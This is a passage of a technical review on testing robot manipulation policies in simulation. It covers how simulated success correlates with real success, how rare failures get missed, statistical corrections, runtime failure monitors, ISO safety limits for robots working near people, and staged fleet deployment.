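Other recent studies agree. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports r = 0.91 for four policies on three tasks. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) reports at least 0.897, even though soft objects are hard to simulate. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced the ranking of eight policies on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot tests, using 100 hours of graphics-processor time. Cui and colleagues compared four versions of their policy in 250 real runs and 5,000 simulated ones. The two sets of scores agreed well, even though the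 person running the real tests did not know the simulated results.

The highest correlation, 0.983 for six policies, comes from *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026). But the simulator in that study received each policy's sequence of actions, apparently from the real session, and only had to predict their results. That is an easier test than having the policy react to simulated images, because the actions can reveal what happened. For example, a second reach for an object suggests that the first one failed.

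Together these studies are good evidence that simulation can help engineers choose between policies, but the simulated success rates are less reliable. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a robot's actual workplace in simulation, simulated success was generally 7 to 14 percentage points below real success. The gap was much larger in *SimFoundry* (2026). The table gives its results for three large pretrained policies on two tasks.

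| Policy | Stacking dishes, real | Stacking dishes, simulated | Storing a marker, real | Storing a marker, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 100% | 34% | 48% | 4% |
| π₀.₅ | 100% | 64% | 60% | 20% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% | 32% | 0% |

The correlations are 0.883 and 0.915, and the simulator never reversed the order of two policies. But an engineer who trusted the simulated success rates would have rejected π₀ for stacking dishes, a task it performed perfectly on the real robot, and would have thought π₀.₅ almost twice as good.

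A correlation of 0.88 across only three policies is also weak evidence, because three pairs of unrelated random numbers would reach it about 16% of the time. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked its ranking against reality for one task and three policies, because its simulated scenes are so difficult to recreate in the real world.

Correlation also depends on how much the policies' real success rates vary. Suppose a simulator's success rates are off by about 5 percentage points, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Then r is about 0.99 if the real rates have a standard deviation of 30 points, but about 0.37 if all the policies are good and the standard deviation is 2 points. Including half-trained policies, as Wang and colleagues did, widens the spread and makes a high correlation easier to reach.

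*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give inaccurate results for a policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator. Engineers usually want to test new policies most.

### Why a high correlation does not extend to rare failures

A failure that occurs in 5 of 10,000 attempts lowers a policy's success rate by 0.05 percentage points. If a simulator is perfect except that it lacks this failure, and the real success rates of the policies tested have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the correlation between simulated and real success stays above 0.9999, even if only some of the policies suffer from the failure. A simulator could therefore leave out every serious accident, if such accidents are this rare, and still look almost perfect in a study that measures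 this correlation.

Serious failures can also have different causes from ordinary ones. A grasping policy may usually fail because it misjudges an object's position, and a simulator with good images will reproduce that. The same policy may injure someone because its arm swings wide when a cable catches on the table. An engineer cannot estimate how often the cable will catch from how often the policy misjudges positions. A faster policy may even complete more tasks but hit people harder, which would rank it higher on success and lower on safety.

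The correlation for serious failures would be hard to measure directly. Distinguishing a policy that fails once in 2,000 attempts from one that fails once in 1,000 would take about 47,000 real trials of each, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of six such policies would need more than 250,000 trials.

### Correcting a simulator with a few real trials

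Engineers who want a success rate instead of a ranking can measure the simulator's error and subtract it. SureSim, proposed by Badithela and colleagues, does this in five steps.

1. Decide which real conditions the policy has to handle, and draw a large number of them at random.
2. Recreate each condition in simulation, run the policy there and record the score f, between 0 and 1.
3. Pick n of the conditions at random, set them up in reality, run the robot and record the real score Y.
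4. Average f over all the conditions, then add the average of Y − f over the n conditions with both scores.
5. Calculate a confidence interval with a method that is valid for any number of trials and assumes only that the scores lie between known limits.

Suppose 60 real trials average 0.70, the matching simulations average 0.80, and all 760 simulations average 0.78. The simulated average was 0.10 too high where the engineers could check it, so subtracting 0.10 from 0.78 gives a corrected estimate of 0.68.

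Unlike the guarantees for randomised training, this one does not assume that any simulated world matches reality. The real trials measure the effect of the simulator's errors, including those nobody has identified, so a bad simulator widens the interval but does not invalidate it.

How much the simulations help depends on how well the paired scores agree. With unlimited simulation, the remaining variance of the estimate is the variance of Y − f divided by n. If real and simulated scores have the same variance σ² and a correlation of ρ, this is

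2σ²(1 − ρ)/n,

compared with σ²/n for the real trials alone. The simulations therefore help only if ρ is above 0.5. This ρ describes the same policy in different conditions, which is harder to get right than the correlation between the average scores of different policies.

The team tried SureSim with about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could do this with other objects. They gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for grasping an object but failing to place it. With 60 objects tested both in reality and in simulation, and 700 more in simulation only, ρ was 0.72 and the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real objects than real trials alone would have needed to get an interval that narrow. For the general-purpose policy π₀, with ρ at 0.59, the reduction was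 over 20%.

In another test of π₀, the team placed the objects only in the three easier starting positions. The policy did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained (the correlation was about −0.05). SureSim therefore did no better than the real trials alone. This is awkward for safety work, because a better policy may leave less variation for the simulator to predict.

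The guarantee assumes that the engineers draw all the conditions independently from the distribution they want to know about. Even the laboratory test met this assumption only roughly. The extra simulated objects came from digital libraries, and since no collection of thousands of real objects with matching computer models exists, the team assumed its 120 objects approximated the real distribution. The assumption is harder to meet for a household robot, because nobody has a list of all kitchens to draw from at random, and people change their behaviour as they get used to the robot.

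SureSim does not solve the problem of rare failures either. An effect present in 0.1% of operation has a 94% chance of appearing in none of the 60 real trials. The interval for the average score is still valid, because it is 16 percentage points wide and the effect moves the average by only 0.05 percentage points. If an engineer instead counted serious failures and found none in the 60 real runs or the simulated ones, no valid method could bound the real failure rate below 4.9% with 95% confidence. The 60 real trials alone give the same bound, and the simulated runs cannot lower it because the simulator might be missing every failure.

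### Simulators learned from video

An alternative to a simulator built on fixed equations is a world model, a neural network that learns from recordings of a robot to predict the next camera image from earlier images and the robot's commands. A policy can act on the predicted images as if they came from a camera. Nobody has to write equations for cloth or gear friction, because their visible effects are in the recordings. A world model can therefore reproduce an effect that its builders never thought of, which a conventional simulator cannot do with any choice of parameters.

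But the network can learn the effect only if it appears often enough in the recordings. Wang and colleagues collected about 600 recordings for each real task, which took roughly six hours. An effect present in 0.1% of operation has a 55% chance of being absent from all 600. The effect also has to be visible in the images, which are 128 pixels wide by default. If one covers 60 cm of table, each pixel covers nearly 5 mm, and a tool that stops 2.5 mm short of its target looks much the same as one that reaches it.

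The recordings also contain too many successes. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) altered successful commands so that the robot should fail, for instance by weakening its grip or making it let go early. They tested 12 world models and versions of them, and found a widespread tendency to show the task succeeding anyway, which they call optimism bias. Realistic images did not indicate accurate predictions. The researchers attribute the bias to robot datasets, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations. A network trained on them learns to predict success from the look of the scene and gives too little weight to the commands.

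Ma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 324,000 short simulated segments, which they chained in groups of 20 to 30 to form complete attempts. The most useful world models for testing policies were those that followed the robot's commands faithfully over a whole attempt, not those with the most realistic pictures. Small errors add up, so if each segment had a 98% chance of keeping the objects where they should be, only 60% of 25-segment chains would be free of errors.

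*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether these simulators reproduce failures. The researchers ran five policies on 20 two-armed tasks in a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality, and then in seven world models. For each failed attempt, they recorded the stage at which it went wrong and whether the robot had chosen the wrong action or carried out the right one badly. The table gives the average correlation across policies for success rates and for failures at each stage, and the average error in how often each type of failure occurred. The first row compares two runs of the conventional simulator.

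| Simulator | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failure stages | Error in failure types (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, run again | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6.1 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 15.9 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18.4 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17.1 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21.1 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 23.6 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 33.5 |
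| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22.4 |

DW05 was the best at predicting which policies succeed more often, but it was almost useless for predicting where they fail. The success correlations are much lower than in the studies of real robots, partly because Zhang and colleagues calculated them separately for each task, with five policies at a time, and then averaged them. Errors that would cancel out if the results were averaged across tasks first still lower these correlations.

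They also looked for small changes in a scene that made a policy much less reliable. They moved, turned or resized an object until the success rate differed by at least 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings, and collected 60 such pairs. In 400 of 420 comparisons, the world models understated the size of the change. One policy always succeeded with a bottle turned to −60° and always failed at −80°. Four world models predicted that its success rate would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Safety engineers need to know where such sudden drops begin, but these world models mostly failed to show them.

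*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy trained inside a world model, rather than only tested there, may learn to exploit the model's mistakes, such as objects that vanish or contacts that could not happen. The survey recommends testing whether policies can do this before relying on the simulator.

*ProWorld* (2026) tries to correct the optimism by adding failed attempts to the training data. Collecting failures on a real robot is slow and can damage it, so these attempts come from a conventional physics simulator. The network learns what a dropped or missed object looks like, but only for failures that that simulator's equations can produce.

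## Finding and limiting failures the simulator does not contain

A failure that no simulator can produce may still occur on a real robot. Engineers can look for such failures on real robots and limit the harm from the ones they miss. The methods for doing this don't require simulating the missing effect, but each makes its own assumptions.

### Counting the failures seen only once

Suppose a robot has completed 2,000 real trials, and its engineers have sorted the failures into 12 kinds, five of which occurred only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next trial will show a new kind of failure. It is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials, here 5/2,000, or 0.25%.

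The reason is that a trial, had it come last, would have shown a new kind of failure only if no other trial showed that kind, which is true of exactly five of the 2,000 trials. If the trials are independent and nothing changes between them, each was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last trial shows a new kind of failure is about five in 2,000.

In symbols, let pᵢ be the chance that a trial ends in a failure of kind i. In n trials, that kind occurs exactly once with probability n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by n gives

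E[number of kinds seen once] / n = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹.

Each term on the right is the chance that kind i stays absent for n − 1 trials and then occurs in the next one. The estimate does not require a list of the possible kinds, or even a guess at how many there are, so it is especially useful for measuring the frequency of failures nobody has thought of.

At a rate of 0.25%, a robot that does 200 tasks a day would show a new kind of failure about every two days. But five is a small count, and chance could easily have made it two or ten, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.1% and 0.6%.

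The estimate ignores severity, so a dropped spoon counts the same as a broken wrist. It also depends on how the engineers sort failures. If they file every dropped object under "drop", a drop with a new cause won't count as new. If every kind of failure seen so far has occurred at least twice, the estimate is zero, even though a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per trial has an 82% chance of not appearing in 2,000 trials. For rare serious accidents, engineers still need the much larger numbers of trials calculated earlier.

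The count also applies only while the policy and the conditions stay the same. Retraining changes the policy. Moving from a laboratory to people's kitchens changes the conditions, and so do people when they change their habits around a robot.

### People who see what the policy cannot

Someone watching a robot can recognise a mistake they would never have predicted. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) use this ability in *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* to find what they call blind spots. A blind spot is an observation for which the policy's action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that observation.

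One example is a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. A policy trained there cannot represent an ambulance, so it treats one as a large white car and keeps driving when it should pull over. More training in that simulator won't help. Retraining on real roads may not help either, because an ambulance and a large white car look the same to the policy but call for different actions. A program that looks for unfamiliar observations will also miss the problem, because a large white car is familiar.

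The method has five steps.

1. A person either corrects the policy while it acts, or performs the task while a program compares each action with the one the policy would have chosen.
2. The program labels each observation as acceptable or unacceptable every time it occurs. One reliable "unacceptable" is enough to mark a blind spot. Many "acceptable" labels don't rule one out, because the ambulance may not have come past yet.
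3. A statistical procedure estimates how noisy the labels are. If two drivers act differently, for example, both may be driving safely.
4. A classifier learns from the labels which other observations are likely to be blind spots.
5. In operation, the policy asks a person what to do whenever the classifier predicts a blind spot.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple video games, with altered versions standing in for the real world. In one, a bird had to fly between copper or steel pipes. The policy could not see the material, and flying high near a copper pipe incurred a heavy penalty. The table gives results for a lenient overseer, who objected only to serious mistakes.

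| When the policy asked for help | Average reward | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 12.7 | 100% |
| Never | −316.2 | 0% |
| At blind spots learned from corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations | −186.5 | 23% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations, after a review of every difference | −373.5 | 5% |

With corrections, the policy recovered 58% of the reward it lost by never asking, and it asked only about one time in seven. The method in the last row did worse than never asking, even though its labels were more accurate. The expert always flew low near copper pipes, so the review marked the starting positions as safe, and the classifier learned nothing about the places where the policy would go. The policy flew high there without asking for help.

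Corrections have a similar weakness. A good overseer intervenes before the policy reaches danger, so the classifier gets no labels from the dangerous states. Ramakrishnan and colleagues improved results by predicting where the policy would have gone next and labelling those states as unacceptable too.

This approach works only if blind spots correlate with something the policy can sense, because otherwise the classifier has nothing to learn from. For example, ambulances tend to be large, so a classifier can learn to be careful around large vehicles. The tests also involved no robot and used a program in place of a human overseer, who would react late and sometimes look away.

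### Stopping when the training data no longer settle what to do

A policy can also learn to stop itself without anyone labelling its mistakes. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study policies that imitate an expert. The expert demonstrates the task first in the training environment, where the engineers record both states and actions, and then in the real environment, where they record only the states, as a video might.

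Their algorithm collects all the policies that reproduce the demonstrations exactly, chooses one to run, and then chooses a small set of the others as validators. The robot follows the chosen policy as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops as soon as one would act differently.

Assuming the expert is one of the policies that fit the demonstrations, any step they all agree on is one the expert would take too. Checking every such policy would be impractical and would stop the robot too often, but a small set is nearly as good. Suppose the algorithm draws 20 policies at random from the same distribution and uses 19 as validators. By symmetry, the chance that the remaining one disagrees before any validator does is at most 1 in 20. An argument from game theory extends this to any fixed policy, including the expert's unknown one.

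With n demonstrations and n real recordings, two quantities are then at most of the order of

√(log|Π| / n),

apart from smaller logarithmic factors, where |Π| is the number of policies the algorithm can choose from. One is the chance that the robot stops in the training environment. The other is its extra cost in the real environment, compared with the expert's, up to the moment it stops, as a fraction of the largest possible total cost. This version of the result is for policies that always choose the same action in the same state. For policies that choose at random, the bound shrinks more slowly.

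This guarantee allows the physics of the real environment to differ from the training environment in any way. Unlike the guarantees for domain randomisation, it doesn't require the real world to be in or close to the randomised family, but it does require an expert who has already worked in the real environment, in conditions that include the effect the simulator lacks.

Rare effects are a problem here too. An effect present in 0.1% of operation can raise the average cost by at most 0.1% of the maximum, so a 1% guarantee holds even if the robot never stops for it. Ignoring constants, a 0.1% guarantee would take about a million times log|Π| recordings.

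The guarantee also does not limit how often the robot stops in the real environment, unless the difference between the two environments is limited. A robot that stopped immediately every time would meet the safety condition but do no work.

Goel and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated lunar lander trained in still air and then flown in wind. They used 30 demonstrations and 30 recordings in each of 20 repetitions, and chose three validators using a simpler rule than the one they analysed. With a suitable threshold, the policy almost never handed over control in still air but often did so in wind, and these handovers improved flight performance. This shows that the approach can detect one large, constant change, which is easier than detecting an occasional one.

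Stopping also has to be safe. A robot that stops while tilting a pan of hot oil can still cause an accident. Goel and colleagues show that if the expert takes over as soon as the policy stops, the whole task goes nearly as well as if the expert had done all of it. The policy therefore seldom stops in a situation the expert can't rescue, but an expert has to be ready to take over at once.

### What a runtime monitor misses

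Most robots have no expert available, and many have no recordings of one. A runtime monitor, which needs neither, calculates a score from the robot's sensor readings and planned actions as the robot works, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Engineers often set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses only successful runs. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) sets it at the highest score in 19 such runs. If a new successful run is like the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to contain the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm during the new run is at most 1 in 20.

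This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. It also assumes that later runs resemble the 19. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) points out that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changed surroundings break this assumption, and a monitor is most needed in such conditions.

In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that combines two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the camera images are. A network with fixed random weights converts features of each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful runs. The second network makes larger errors on images unlike those it learned from, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar scene. The other score measures how uncertain the policy is. The monitor generates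 many action sequences for the same observation and estimates their entropy, which is low if they cluster around a few clear options and high if they follow no clear pattern. Variance would be a poor measure because a policy that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right produces very different actions even when it is working well.

A policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene, and it may hesitate briefly during a successful run, so the monitor normally raises an alarm only if both scores have been high for several steps. The table gives averages over three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair).

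| Alarm rule | Covered by the guarantee | Failures caught | False alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold | No | 91% | 35% |
| Both scores high, threshold that varies during the run | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Both scores high, constant threshold | Yes | 59% | 13% |
| Either score high, constant threshold | No | 93% | 57% |

The guarantee was meant to limit false alarms to between 1% and 10%, depending on the setting. The measured rates were higher, at 16% and 13%, probably because many of the successful test runs took place in scenes the researchers had deliberately altered.

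Even a 16% false-alarm rate is high for a robot that seldom fails. If the robot fails in 1% of its tasks, then in 1,000 tasks the monitor would catch about 7 of the 10 failures and raise about 158 false alarms. People who have to check more than 20 false alarms for every real one may start to ignore all alarms.

A newer monitor, for large pretrained policies, has similar limits. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, train two copies of a policy on the same data in a different order and measure how much the copies disagree about what to do. The monitor left 81% of successful runs alone. The average of that rate and the share of failures it caught was 72%, which implies that it caught about 63% of failures. On the real robot the average was 73%. Using four copies raised it to 78%, but each decision then took about two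 and a half times as long as without the monitor.

No monitor can reliably catch a failure that gives no warning in the data the monitor receives. Suppose a mug has a hairline crack under its handle. Until the handle breaks, the images, forces and joint angles are the same as for a sound mug, so a monitor using those readings raises an alarm equally often for both. If it raises false alarms for 16% of sound mugs, it will also flag 16% of cracked ones by chance.

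Poor sensors have the same effect, for example when a camera's resolution is too low to show that a tool has stopped short of its target. In other cases the warning comes too late, as when a foot lands badly and the impact is over in 50 milliseconds. Some harm happens only after the robot has finished, such as when someone trips over a box it put down neatly at the top of a dark staircase.

Blind spots are even harder to detect, because both the scene and the policy's response seem normal. Two copies of a policy that never learned about ambulances will both keep driving, so comparing them will not reveal the mistake. Römer and colleagues note that a scene may look simple but be difficult for the policy, for instance because of complex contact.

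### Limits that hold whatever the policy does

Engineers can also restrict the robot in ways that don't depend on predicting or detecting a failure. A separate safety controller, with its own sensors, checks the robot's speed and surroundings and can slow or stop it whatever the policy commands. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers such limits. Its 2025 edition includes most of ISO/TS 15066, the earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people.

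Speed and separation monitoring keeps enough distance for the robot to stop before anyone reaches it. Suppose an arm moves at 1 m/s, its safety controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed the guidance assumes when the person's actual speed isn't measured, covers 64 cm in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 10 cm before it starts to brake and another 15 cm while braking. The minimum distance is therefore 89 cm, plus allowances for measurement errors and for how far a person can reach in before the sensors notice.

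This calculation also assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. A hand reaching in at 2 m/s travels 80 cm in the same 0.4 s, so the allowances must cover another 16 cm.

Power and force limiting permits contact but keeps it mild. ISO/TS 15066 treats a collision as two masses meeting with a spring between them, which gives a maximum speed of

v = F / √(μk).

F is the highest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ is m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the moving masses of the robot and the body part. For a brief blow to the chest, the guidance gives a limit of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a mass of 40 kg. An arm with 5 kg of moving mass may travel at up to 0.84 m/s, and one with 20 kg at up to 0.49 m/s.

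These limits would have protected people from many of the failures described so far. A force limit stops a policy from pushing harder and harder, even if nothing has detected the lost motion or jammed part that caused it. But the limits rely on sensors that detect people, brakes that work and a correct figure for the moving mass. They also cover only some kinds of harm, since a slow, gentle robot can still spill boiling water, pull a shelf over or hand someone the wrong medicine.

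ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though every component works as designed. It classifies driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers reduce the known hazards by redesigning the system or restricting where it operates, and look for unknown ones through varied tests and driving on real roads. The standard requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but doesn't require proof that no unknown hazards are left.

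In this scheme, simulation is most useful for known hazards. It can reveal unexpected combinations of familiar effects, but other unknown hazards have to be found on the road or, for a robot, in the workplace.

### When stopping is the hazard

The usual last resort for a fixed robot arm is to cut the power. Brakes then lock the joints and hold the arm in place. A humanoid has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so cutting its power makes it fall over.

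A humanoid the size of TOCABI, 180 cm tall and weighing about 100 kg, has its centre of mass roughly 90 cm above the floor. Falling flat would release nearly 900 joules. If it toppled like a rigid pole from a tilt of 5°, it would hit the floor about 1.3 seconds later, with its head moving at around 7 m/s. A real robot would probably crumple and land less hard, but an emergency stop that made it fall would still endanger anyone within 1.8 metres.

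The robot could instead kneel or sit down before its power goes off. That takes time and requires working motors, sensors and balance software, any of which may be what failed. A wide wheeled base avoids the problem but is poorly suited to stairs and rough ground. Otherwise, engineers have to keep people further away than the robot can fall, which rules out much of the work humanoids are supposed to do.

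In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must balance actively. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, but on 2 October described the rules and safety standards for them as nowhere near ready. The article is a short summary of a magazine piece and doesn't name any standards, so it is only weak evidence of the ISO work's progress.

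### Releasing robots in stages

Some failures will appear only in use, so engineers can first deploy robots where failures would do little damage. A company might start with a few slow robots behind a fence, then let trained staff work beside them, and only later allow higher speeds, more sites and members of the public. At each stage, it uses the results of real trials to decide whether to go on.

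The same caution applies to software updates, because every robot in a fleet usually runs the same policy. Suppose an update introduces a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. A fleet of 500 robots doing 200 tasks a day each would have about ten such failures on the first day. If only ten robots received the update, the first failure would appear after about five days on average, and the engineers could withdraw the update before it reached the other 490.

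Small stages also reveal fewer failures. Ten robots would complete 10,000 tasks in those five days, far too few to reveal a failure that happens once in a million tasks. Each new stage also exposes the policy to human behaviour that the previous one did not.

Once a failure has occurred, engineers can add its cause to the simulator. They can represent lost motion, for example, as a parameter with a range, and the policy can learn to cope with every amount in that range, including amounts no real motor has yet shown. Domain randomisation works best in such cases, but engineers have to find an effect before they can randomise it.

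How quickly this makes a robot safer depends on how many kinds of failure remain. Suppose the unknown failures together affect 1 task in 1,000, and engineers completely remove each kind after it first occurs. If there are ten kinds, each affecting 1 task in 10,000, the engineers will almost certainly have found all of them after a fleet has done 100,000 tasks. If there are 1,000 kinds, each affecting 1 task in a million, they will have found only about 95 by then, and the failure rate will have dropped by less than 10%.

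The Good-Turing estimate can help distinguish these cases. In the first, nearly every kind of failure will have occurred several times, so few will have occurred only once. In the second, about 90 kinds will have occurred exactly once, so the estimated rate of new failures is 0.09%, close to the original 0.1%. The policy must stay fixed while engineers count, so they have to choose between fixing each failure immediately and measuring how many are left. If none of the known failures is dangerous, they can do some of both by keeping the old policy on part of the fleet.

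Koetsier quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who argues that robots have to learn from every unexpected situation and failure, and that humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building the systems to do so. iMerit sells data services for training AI, so it has an interest in this view. Even if his estimate is wrong, a company can't add a failure to its simulator if nobody recorded what happened.

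Each repair also produces a new policy. Engineers can check in simulation that it handles the old failures, and should keep those tests for every later version. But the retrained policy may move differently in situations unrelated to the repair, and may fail there in ways the old one did not.
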